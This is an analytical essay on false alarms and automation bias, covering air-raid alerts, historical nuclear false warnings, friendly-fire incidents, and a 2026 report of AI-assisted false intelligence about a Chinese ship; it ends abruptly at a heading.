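This differs from the cry-wolf effect in laboratory experiments, because people seemed to tire of alerts, or get used to danger, whether or not the alerts were accurate. The comparison is rough, since it only separates areas above and below the median, and people may not know their local false-alarm rate. But it suggests that greater accuracy alone won't keep people responding if they still spend hours a day under alert.

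Van Dijcke and colleagues estimate that the alerts prevented between 1,269 and 1,617 civilian casualties, equal to 35 to 45 per cent of those that occurred. They also estimate that 8 to 15 per cent of the actual casualties could have been avoided if people had kept responding as they did at first. Both estimates assume that the early link between movement and fewer casualties was causal and stayed the same. No part of Ukraine was without alerts to serve as a comparison.

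The decline was also partly reversible. On days when the government issued a special nationwide warning about credible intelligence of an attack, people responded about 50 per cent more strongly than to similar alerts in the same period. The special warnings were rare and gave a reason, and either could explain the difference. If rarity was the cause, issuing them more often would weaken their effect too.

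### Air-raid alerts in Israel

An official who works on the Israeli military's warning system told The Media Line for *Missile Barrage, Endless Sirens* that there was no clear sign of a large fall in people's response to alerts, although some leave shelters early or keep driving. This was an impression rather than a measurement, and the official represents the organisation that issues the alerts.

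Myers JDC Brookdale's *Preferences and Protective Spaces among the Israeli public* (2026) surveyed 1,000 people in late March 2026, about a month into the war with Iran. Two-thirds said they always went to a protected space when the sirens sounded, and another 16 per cent said they usually did. People with a protected room in their own apartment or on their own floor were more likely to go. When people did not go, their main reasons were tiredness, lack of motivation and a belief that a missile was unlikely to hit them.

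These figures are high after years of alerts, but people tend to overstate how well they follow official advice. In an earlier Israeli survey, described in *Analysis of public responses to preparedness policies*, 56 per cent of respondents said they had collected a gas mask, when the true national figure was about 32 per cent. The survey's figure for flu vaccination was too high by a similar factor. That factor can't be applied directly to sheltering, but the true share could be well below 82 per cent. The 2026 survey covers only one week, so it can't show whether the share was rising or falling.

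Israel divides the country into about 1,700 areas and tries to alert only those at risk. The official said the military had narrowed its early warnings as the conflict went on, partly to keep the public's trust. The Ukrainian results suggest that narrowing the warnings might work mainly by reducing the time each person spends under alert.

Unnecessary alerts also cause injuries. From the start of the war to 30 March 2026, ambulances and others took 2,138 Israelis to hospital after they were hurt on the way to shelter, according to Ynetnews' *Over 2,000 Israelis injured rushing to shelters*. Five, all aged 70 or older, were seriously injured. Many of the 2,138 were presumably responding to real missiles, so the figure doesn't measure harm from false alarms, but it shows that a very low criterion for issuing alerts can lead to injuries even when nobody retaliates.

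### When the alert itself is fake

On 1 November 2026 hackers broke into Ukraine's alert app. A monitoring service counted 122 false alerts in seven minutes, including warnings of radiation and a nuclear attack (Averre, 2026, *In the Russia-Ukraine war, nothing Is sacred*). Other warning services that rely on the official data repeated the alerts, and some loudspeakers in the Lviv region broadcast a false radiation warning. Hours later, users of a Russian government app received warnings that nuclear warheads were on their way.

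For a Ukrainian, a second app or a loudspeaker outside would have seemed to confirm the warning, but the second warning could have come from the same hacked source. People in Hawaii faced a similar difficulty in 2018, when a false missile alert arrived through official channels. Members of the public usually have no sensor data, so they can only compare one message with another.

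## The record of false warnings of missile attack

Military crews, unlike the public, can check a warning against sensor data. Several of the best-documented false warnings of a nuclear attack ended when officers saw that the sensors showed no missiles.

The best records of false missile warnings are American and cover about eighteen months in 1979 and 1980. Two senators, congressional auditors and the secretary of defense looked into those false alarms, and the U.S. government has since released many of the documents. Accounts of Soviet and Russian cases depend much more on participants' memories.

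### The moon over Greenland, 1960

In October 1960 a new warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). That account draws on an official history, Wainstein's *Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning*. An echo from the moon takes more than two and a half seconds to return. By then the radar has sent many more pulses, so equipment built for targets a few thousand kilometres away can register the echo as the return of a recent pulse from a much closer object.

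Officers soon recognised the report as false. In the usual account, they had reason to doubt it because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the United Nations. Popular accounts also say NORAD went to its highest alert, but the Archive's summary doesn't mention that.

### How often a warning reached a conference

By the late 1970s, officers discussed possible threats at three levels of conference. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two members of the Senate Armed Services Committee, gives the number of conferences held at each level.

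| Conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display conference, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display conference on a possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conference | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conference | 0 | 0 |

The routine conferences dealt with harmless detections and changes to the sensors. Officers met about a possible threat roughly once every four days. About every four and a half months, they called a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference, which brings in the president, had never taken place.

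These figures come closest to a measured false-alarm rate for nuclear warning, but they count conferences rather than errors. Officers held routine conferences almost three times as often in early 1980 as in 1979, but a change in sensors or rules could cause such a rise even if the danger stayed the same. The figures are also of little use for measuring faults in computers and communications. NORAD told the senators that its equipment might send out false information two or three times a year, but it had kept no records of this before June 1980.

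*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, lists a fifth threat assessment conference, on 6 June 1980. But a White House memorandum written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), states that officers contained the alarm without calling such a conference, so the senators' count of four is probably right.

### One radar reports a missile, 3 October 1979

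At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command centre telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. One of three radars on the West Coast had reported that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) described the "chilling" experience of hearing NORAD repeat its high confidence in the system and wondering how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

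Under the rules, the duty officer should have opened a higher-level conference that included Brzezinski and the secretary of defense. The officer considered doing so but decided against it because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Waiting for the predicted impact shows whether a missile is real, but too late to act on the warning. Odom noted that the White House could have put the president on the line instantly, but with only uncertain data to go on.

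Hart and Goldwater attribute the alarm to a rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit. Two days after the event, however, Odom (1979) reported in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that investigators' further work had made a falling Soviet object look less probable, and that the radar's software was supposed to distinguish such objects from missiles. The senators don't explain why the conclusion changed. Their explanation is plausible, though, because another radar had reported a falling object with high confidence a few weeks earlier.

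### A simulated attack on live screens, 9 November 1979

Five weeks later, a simulation of a massive Soviet attack, used for testing NORAD's computers, got into the live warning display. It appeared on screens at NORAD, at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, told President Carter in a memorandum that NORAD's staff could not immediately recognise the attack as false. The memorandum is filed with Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979).

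Investigators never established that a technician caused the false alarm by loading a training tape by mistake, though *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) gives this usual explanation. NORAD's commander reported that four months of tests had not reproduced the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it (Hartinger, 1980).

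According to Brown, officials at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that something was wrong, and NORAD's staff began to notice at about the same time. NORAD's display showed over 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars that should have detected them showed none, and the satellites showed no launches. Both the radars and the satellites were working normally.

Accounts differ on how long it took to recognize the warning as false. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* states that the test data ran for three minutes and that NORAD took eight minutes to determine that no attack was under way. Brown and the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979), which briefed the NATO allies, both state that the data were correctly identified in under six minutes. These figures can all be right if officers suspected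 an error within a minute, agreed on it within six, and received NORAD's formal assessment after eight.

According to a National Security Archive headline, however, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack *was* under way. The headline, or the document behind it, is probably missing a "no". Otherwise, NORAD reached the wrong conclusion after the other command posts had reached the right one, yet nobody called a missile attack conference.

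Later accounts also describe a larger response. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's flying command post, without the president aboard. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces went on higher alert, but Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) reports that bombers and missiles went on full alert, and The Harvard Crimson's *How Likely Is Accidental Nuclear War* reports that the crews of about 1,000 missile silos went on alert.

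Commanders almost certainly did not notify the president, although Smith, in *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, an article from a military press office, writes that they did. According to the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*, Carter wrote on Brown's memorandum, "This was a serious mistake and should have been reported to me immediately."

An alert of the missile crews is harder to rule out. Brown had an interest in reassuring the president, and Brzezinski's deputy complained that the memorandum made it impossible to work out what had happened. Still, the memorandum was a secret report to a president who could ask questions, so it is better evidence than a newspaper summary.

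The best-known story about this alarm may be about a different one. Robert Gates, later secretary of defense, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. In 2012 the National Security Archive dated the call to 9 November. But the November alarm came in mid-morning, Washington time, while a false alarm on 3 June 1980 began at 2:26 a.m. and also produced missile counts that jumped from hundreds to thousands. Gates was retelling what Brzezinski remembered, so the date and details are uncertain.

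### Test data again, then real missiles, March 1980

Before the November alarm, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for tests, but officials refused for lack of money. Tests continued on the live system, and test data entered it as real data twice more, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On 5 March 1980, a radar computer matched a simulated missile to a real target. The next day, an operator's error at Buckley led staff in Australia to put a switch in the wrong position.

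Officers caught both errors immediately, and no forces reacted. Everyone involved in the 6 March test had received 72 hours' notice and stayed connected by an open voice line. Such notice makes a false alarm easy to explain, but it could also make it easier to dismiss a real warning that arrives during a test.

The threat assessment conference of 15 March (the evening of 14 March in Washington) concerned real missiles. Soviet forces had launched four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands in training. Early tracking data gave a range of possible destinations, which for one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that the conference ended after five minutes, when the missiles came down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east. By then SAC had changed its readiness and the president's flying command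 post had started to roll.

In this case the sensors had correctly detected missiles, but it was difficult to judge where the missiles were going. Odom thought calling the conference had been prudent.

### A faulty chip, May and June 1980

NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by continuously sending them messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In the spring of 1980 a 46-cent chip in the equipment that assembled these messages began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. On 28 May SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and a screen at a reserve command post also showed thousands. The display was so brief that nobody ordered an alert.

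On 3 June the fault lasted much longer. The timings below come from Brown's report to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 missiles, and the count quickly jumps to 200 |
| Under 2 | SAC sends bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 missiles |
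| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200, and the duty officer opens a missile display conference |
| Shortly afterwards | The Pentagon's screen shows 220 land-based missiles, all of which have supposedly landed already; the duty officer calls a threat assessment conference |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

Officers told the Senate investigation that they disbelieved the screens because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different things. NORAD's own warning screen received its information by another route, so it showed no false data. But NORAD had no display of what it was sending to everyone else.

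People added to the confusion. *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper (Budura, 1980), records that the Atlantic Command wrongly reported indications of its own. According to Hart and Goldwater, the Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference partly to end the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference also set off preparations to launch the Pacific Command's flying command post, which took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no attack and stayed up for several hours.

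On 6 June NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missile warnings recurred. Software installed after 3 June to detect a repeat did not identify the recurrence immediately, and SAC's crews started their engines again. This alert lasted 17 minutes. NORAD then switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software.

Investigators blamed the chip, but Brown wrote to Carter in July that they could not make it fail again, and Carter marked that sentence with an exclamation mark.

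### What the military changed

NORAD began tracing each message to make sure what went out matched what had gone in. It gave its commanders a display of outgoing warnings and replaced the blank attack warnings with test messages that had no space for a missile count. It also moved tests to a separate site, which cost $16 million. These changes made false warnings less likely or easier to recognise, without requiring more evidence of a real attack.

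A change to the bomber rules did require more evidence. Until June 1980, SAC's duty officer had to alert the crews at any indication of an attack. Afterwards, the officer normally had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors. According to Budura's paper, SAC would wait until NORAD had medium or high confidence, or until direct sensor data arrived. The stricter rule would mean fewer needless engine starts, but in a real attack the bombers might lose time they needed to escape. Hart and Goldwater had defended the June engine starts as prudent for that reason.

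The two investigations disagreed about the underlying problem. The senators thought that federal purchasing rules forced NORAD to use obsolete computers. GAO found no link between those rules and the false alarms, which it blamed on procedural mistakes and too few checks on outgoing messages. It thought that better procedures could have prevented the November and June alarms, but that sensors could again wrongly report launches because no system can cover every exception.

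In 1985 GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* found that NORAD had addressed the known problems but that "the false events have not stopped". NORAD's computers still processed data differently from those of other commands, so the command posts could disagree for reasons unrelated to missiles.

### Petrov and the Soviet satellites, 26 September 1983

Soviet warning satellites watched the American missile fields at a shallow angle, towards the edge of the earth. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that a rising missile stood out against black space from this angle, and that sunlight reflected from clouds or snow passed through so much air that it was less likely to cause a false alarm. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, the sun, a satellite and the missile fields lined up so that reflections from high clouds reached the sensor anyway. The computers at a command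 centre near Moscow reported one missile launch and then four more.

The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and that he did not trust the satellite system because it was new. The ground radars detected no missiles, but they could confirm that there were none only after several minutes. Petrov also admitted that he had been far from certain.

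Petrov had little political reason to doubt the warning. Less than four weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, and relations with the United States were very bad. The incident is the clearest case in which distrust of the equipment helped.

Most of the evidence comes from Petrov's recollections, which became public only in the 1990s. He could not order a launch, and the people who could might also have waited for radar confirmation. The popular claim that one man prevented a nuclear war therefore goes beyond this evidence. His argument that a real attack would involve many missiles is also risky as a general rule, since an enemy could begin with a few missiles aimed at the country's leaders.

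### The Norwegian rocket, 25 January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the message didn't reach the Russian radar crews. The crews detected an object rising like a missile launched from a submarine in the Norwegian Sea.

The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, and officers activated the portable terminal that linked him to the nuclear forces. Within minutes, the radar data showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia. It came down in the Arctic, as planned.

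As in March 1980, the radar had detected a real launch, and only the tracking data could show that it wasn't a threat. Analysts have suggested two other reasons for calm: relations with the United States were fairly good, and Russian satellites detected no launches from the American missile fields. Specialists still disagree about whether Russia's leaders ever believed they were under attack. That matters because Barrett and colleagues based their estimate of how leaders respond outside a crisis on this one case. If the leaders never believed the warning, the case can't show how they would respond to a warning they believed.

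### Hawaii, 13 January 2018

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii showed a warning of an incoming ballistic missile that said "This is not a drill." No sensor had detected anything. The state's emergency agency was running an unannounced exercise, and its recorded message contained both the word "exercise" and the phrase "this is not a drill". An employee mistook the message for a real warning and sent the public alert.

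The software prompted the employee to confirm, and the employee did. Strategic Command's two-action rule has the same weakness, because someone who believes that an attack is coming will take both actions.

The military told state officials within about three minutes that there was no missile. Phones did not receive a correction until 38 minutes after the alert, partly because the agency had not prepared one in advance. Nuclear forces did not respond, because the military had its own sensor data and the false alert had not passed through its warning system.

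### What exposed the errors

The decisive evidence that the warnings of November 1979 and June 1980 were false was that the sensors had detected no attack. In June, the impossible and conflicting numbers on the displays would have been enough to raise suspicion. In November, the command posts' displays showed a coherent and realistic attack, so officers had to check the sensors to find out that it was false.

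The military describes independent confirmation as a comparison between infrared and radar data. In these two cases, officers mainly compared NORAD's processed picture with data directly from the sensors. That comparison reveals faults between the sensors and the screens, but it doesn't help when a sensor gives a false reading or detects a real missile whose destination is unknown. In October 1979 and March 1980, officers needed more tracking data or had to wait for the impact.

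Both of those alarms contradict Marsh's statement that the sensor site's display showed no launch in any of the six threat assessment conferences from 1977 to 1983. So faults between the sensors and the commanders caused fewer of these alarms than Marsh suggests.

The role of politics is less clear. Wright thinks that low tension made officers sceptical in November 1979, but the National Security Archive describes relations with Moscow as already difficult, and Brown's memorandum gives only technical reasons.

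### Whether distrust helped

After the November alarm, Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, wrote that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that officials were complacent about them. In June 1980, Brown told Carter he was determined not to let repeated false alarms "cause a real alarm to be ignored".

There is little evidence that such weariness helped in 1980. SAC's bomber crews started their engines on 3 June and again three days later, so the earlier alarms had not stopped them from responding. NORAD launched no fighters in June, perhaps because its own screens never showed the false missiles. That explanation is simpler than the National Security Archive's suggestion that NORAD had learned from November. Duty officers doubted the other screens because, as Brown reported, the same boards that displayed the computer's output also showed that the sensors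 had detected nothing.

Checking the sensors would take little time in a real attack. If they were working, the same quick look that exposed the error in November would confirm the warning. A general distrust of warnings, such as Petrov's distrust of the satellites, would make an officer slower to believe real ones too. In Blair's reconstruction of a Russian attack, the president has seven minutes to deliberate. If officers spent six minutes doubting the first report and the later deadlines stayed the same, the president would have one. If the missile came from a submarine near the coast, there might be only six minutes in total.

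Hart and Goldwater praised the controllers for recognising the bad data in June but noted "an air of confusion" afterwards, and asked whether the crews could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. A crew that has just decided that the computers are faulty could easily attribute the next warning to the same fault. An enemy who could insert false data might exploit this. Checklists help people under pressure, but the senators doubted that anyone could write one for every such situation.

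### How close the calls were

Those who see the false alarms as narrow escapes emphasise that circumstances could easily have been worse. The political scientist Scott Sagan, as summarised by the National Security Archive, argues that officers might have launched bombers if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis. Sagan also thinks that officials who blame a cheap chip or a wrong tape avoid asking why one error could spread so far through the system. Blair argues that a late-1970s option to launch while under attack weakened the older safeguard of confirming that an attack was really in progress.

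Another danger was that Moscow might respond to the American alert. Soviet officers could have noticed American aircraft taking off and raised their own readiness, which American sensors might then have detected. When reporters asked about this in 1980, a defense official would only express hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had already written to Carter to complain that the November error was "fraught with a tremendous danger" and that Carter had apparently not heard of it at the time. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom dismissed the letter as the start of a propaganda campaign. It may have been, but Carter, in his note to Brown, also complained about not being told.

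Hart and Goldwater rejected the idea that the June alarms had brought the United States close to nuclear war. They reasoned that people had correctly judged the machines' false information, and that senior leaders would have had to make many more decisions between starting a bomber's engines and sending it to attack. Brown reached a similar conclusion about November, although by June he was telling Carter that the computer failures were "very serious". The senators listed four threat conferences, contrary to a more recent defence of the system in Warrior Maven, which claims that none has ever taken place. They did confirm that no missile attack conference had taken place by October 1980.

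The documents support Hart and Goldwater on the individual American alarms of 1979 and 1980. None came near an order to launch, and officers had specific evidence that the warnings were false. But these few good outcomes can't show that the safeguards are reliable. If each threat assessment conference had a one-in-four chance of leading to a missile attack conference, there would still be about an 18 per cent chance that none of the six in Marsh's figures would lead to one. All six also took place outside a direct nuclear crisis, at times when officers had most reason to expect an error.

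The safeguards also depended on people comparing what they saw before anyone called the president. Global Zero (2020) notes that the head of Strategic Command might now start by calling the president directly, even on a mobile phone, depending on how well the two know each other. That could save minutes in a real attack, but in a false alarm the president might hear one commander's judgement before hearing from the people who doubted it.

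### Gaps in the record

Because no real attack has ever happened, the record can show that officers recognised false warnings, but not whether they would have believed a true one.

Most of the documents come from officials who had reasons to reassure their readers. In its telegram, the State Department instructed diplomats to emphasise the system's safeguards to allies who were about to decide on new American missiles in Europe. Brown advised Carter to be "brutally honest internally" but to make repairs "with a minimum of publicity".

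An unknown number of other cases remain secret. The public did not learn of the six-second alarm of 28 May 1980 until decades later, and false warnings during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 stayed almost unknown for many years. A 1976 American–Soviet agreement on messages about nuclear incidents apparently remained secret until 2013, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). Blair wrote in the early 1990s that American warning failures had continued after 1980 without triggering alerts, but no public count of them exists to compare with the senators' table.

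Historians can study only the false warnings that ended safely. If one had led to a full nuclear war, there might be nobody left to compile the record, so the absence of such a case is weaker evidence of low risk than it seems.

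## Accidents in which people acted on a machine's assessment

In the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers found the error before anyone fired. In the cases below, people had a machine's information and the authority to hold back, but they fired at the wrong target or came close to acting on a false report.

An accident like this shows that an error can get past a human reviewer, but not how often that happens. Suppose one system's reviewers receive a thousand errors and stop all but one, while another's receive two and stop one. Each system has one accident, and the two investigations could read much alike. Adding the false nuclear warnings, which all ended safely, wouldn't give a success rate, because nobody has counted how many errors reached reviewers in either kind of case.

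### An airliner over the Persian Gulf, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar tracking, displays and missiles. Its captain, Will Rogers, was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship fired about seven minutes later.

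Aegis had tracked the airliner correctly. Navy investigators led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty examined the ship's data tapes, which recorded an aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian identification code. The crew, however, believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them and gaining speed. The label "F-14" came from an operator who had reported a military code. The investigators thought his equipment had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground, because he had left it interrogating the area around the airport after the airliner had flown on.

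The crew's belief that the aircraft was descending is harder to explain. The large screens in front of Rogers didn't show altitude, so operators had to read it from a small separate display and compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. Intelligence reports had also led the crew to expect F-14s at Bandar Abbas and an attack around the 4 July holiday. Fogarty's team blamed stress and "scenario fulfilment", in which people fit what they see to what they expect. Later analysts suggested another cause. Aegis had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a distant American aircraft that was descending, so anyone who asked about the old number would have received the American aircraft's data.

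Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from Aegis. The accident is therefore a poor example of automation bias, although people often cite it as one. The crew of the Vincennes had correct sensor data but relied on spoken reports instead, whereas officers in the false alarm of November 1979 checked their incorrect displays against the sensors.

Rogers had about three minutes and forty seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire, slightly longer than a missile warning crew has for its first judgement. The crew sent repeated radio warnings and got no answer. Someone in the control room called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers acknowledged this, but the reports of a descending fighter continued. His superior approved the engagement based on the ship's own account, so the approval added no independent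 evidence. David Carlson, who commanded a frigate nearby, wrote the following year that he had judged that the aircraft was not a threat.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both of its crew. The system's software had misclassified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the battery's crew believed that they were the target.

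According to the British board of inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide. They queried the aircraft electronically and got no friendly reply, probably because the Tornado's identification equipment had failed. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second way of identifying friendly aircraft. It was also working without its normal communications links, so the crew couldn't easily check with a headquarters that had a wider view of the airspace.

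The board found that the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad, because they covered weapons from all over the world, few of which were likely to appear in Iraq. In the terms used earlier, this was a loose criterion for a target with a very low base rate. The crew were fully trained, but their training focused on recognising generic threats rather than false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real.

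The next day, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired at the battery, damaging its radar but hurting nobody. On 2 April a Patriot unit shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre, a former soldier who writes about autonomous weapons, describes in *Army of None* (2018) how the crew saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, thinking that a person would still have to approve the launch. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready because nobody intervened to stop it.

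The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and published a summary in January 2005. It judged the system a substantial success against Iraqi ballistic missiles. Patriot had engaged nine of them, while coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. The panel noted that Patriot batteries might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely error was likely to occur at some point. The same base-rate problem makes most alarms for a rare event false.

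The panel also found that the system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly and that batteries lacked a shared picture of the airspace. It found that Patriot worked largely automatically and that crews were trained to trust its software. Such a design makes sense against a heavy missile attack, when people couldn't keep up. For the war the crews actually fought, the panel recommended more human involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training to support it.

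### What supervising did to the crews

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since its early years and helped the Army study the accidents. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argued that automation had changed the crew's job without removing the need for skill. Operators who once tracked and identified aircraft now had to supervise software that did both. To recognise the software's errors, an operator must understand the air battle well enough to judge it unaided, and know how the software tends to fail.

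Hawley described Army training in which crews repeated fixed drills until they could perform them quickly, but got little practice in ambiguous situations that required judgement. After Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, many units concluded that they should react fast and trust the system. Early tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the Army did not fully correct the problem or prepare crews for it. Hawley concluded that a system supervised by a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, whatever its formal rules.

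Hawley's account fits Gan and Gan's model, in which an organisation with a better machine invests less in human practice and suffers for it when the machine fails. But his account doesn't measure how much skill the crews lost, because he had no comparable crews who had spent the same years working by hand. Some Patriot operators may never have had the skills that automation is supposed to have worn away. The remedy is similar in either case. Crews need to practise cases in which the software gives a wrong assessment with high confidence, and more hours of the old drills won't be enough.

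Even a well-trained crew might have shot down the Tornado. They would have had one minute to decide, poor communications and no reply identifying the aircraft as friendly. Skill could have helped mainly by making them doubt the system's classification, and they would then have had to risk their lives on that doubt.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

The problem has persisted despite better networks. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was defending an American carrier group in the Red Sea against Houthi drones and missiles when it fired at two of the group's own jets. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that one missile hit the first jet and the other passed one or two plane lengths behind the second. The two aviators in the first jet ejected and survived.

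TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had identified the first jet as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile. Public accounts don't make clear how much the combat system and the crew each contributed to that mistake. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been down for about three hours earlier that evening. Observers on the ship thought that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets were tagged "unknown" instead of "friendly". The Navy's investigators cited a "false belief" that Link 16 and the electronic identification system were working properly.

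That belief affects how a crew interprets the lack of a friendly reply. A missing reply is evidence that an aircraft may be hostile if the identification system works, but it means very little if the system has failed. The Tornado's crew died partly because of the same ambiguity. In missile warning, officers who see no launch on the satellite display also need to know that the satellite is working, as their predecessors did in November 1979.

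The first clear warning from outside the cruiser came from a legal officer in the carrier group, who noticed "blue tracks", the marking for friendly aircraft, on a contact that others were treating as a missile. Someone then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that the group's battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The ship had already fired both missiles by then, but the delay shows that people in a command post can receive information exposing an error and not act on it.

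The investigators held people responsible. According to The Washington Times (2025), they found that the ship's captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team couldn't help him regain it. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". This may be fair, but a captain depends on information assembled by machines and other people, and he may not know which parts of it are unreliable.

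### A report about a Chinese ship, 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because a false intelligence report claimed it was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

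An analyst in a special operations command had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. According to Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026), the chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. With more help from AI, the analyst wrote up the answer as a standard intelligence report, which apparently made it look like any other intelligence product, and it spread through the military.

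Officials examined the report more closely only just before the planned operation, according to the passages of CNN's article reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). By then aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board. Of CNN's four anonymous sources, one described both the aircraft and the preparations to board, one described only the aircraft, and one described only the preparations. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The second claim is a judgement about what China would have done, which nobody can check.

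The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied the story. In Europa Press' *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia* (2026), a defence official said the department was committed to rigorous verification of intelligence, but declined to discuss specific reports or alleged plans. U.S. Central Command, which is responsible for the Middle East, had not responded when The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) appeared. China's government had made no comment by 19 September. A day later, Feng's *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, quoted Chinese analysts who were responding to CNN's account and added no evidence of their own. All of these articles depend on the same four people, so the number of articles doesn't make the story more certain.

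CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying, and Ornedo (2026), in *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, notes that it was unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, points out that the public doesn't know exactly how the analyst used AI to reach the conclusion or how officials discovered the mistake. The chatbot may have invented a fact, misread a genuine document or drawn a bad inference from an ambiguous one. The analyst may have checked its answer carelessly, or not at all. Officials may have found the mistake through a routine check or a lucky suspicion.

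To Keating, the incident appears to be a textbook case of automation bias. That may describe the analyst, but it fits the officials who planned the boarding less well. They seem to have learned only at the end that AI had helped produce the report, so until then they were trusting what looked like a colleague's work. Training them to be sceptical of machines would not have helped unless they knew a machine was involved.

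Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad analysts had always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier for them to be confident and harder to see the source of the data. Schuler, citing CNN, adds that the military has no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

### The school in Minab

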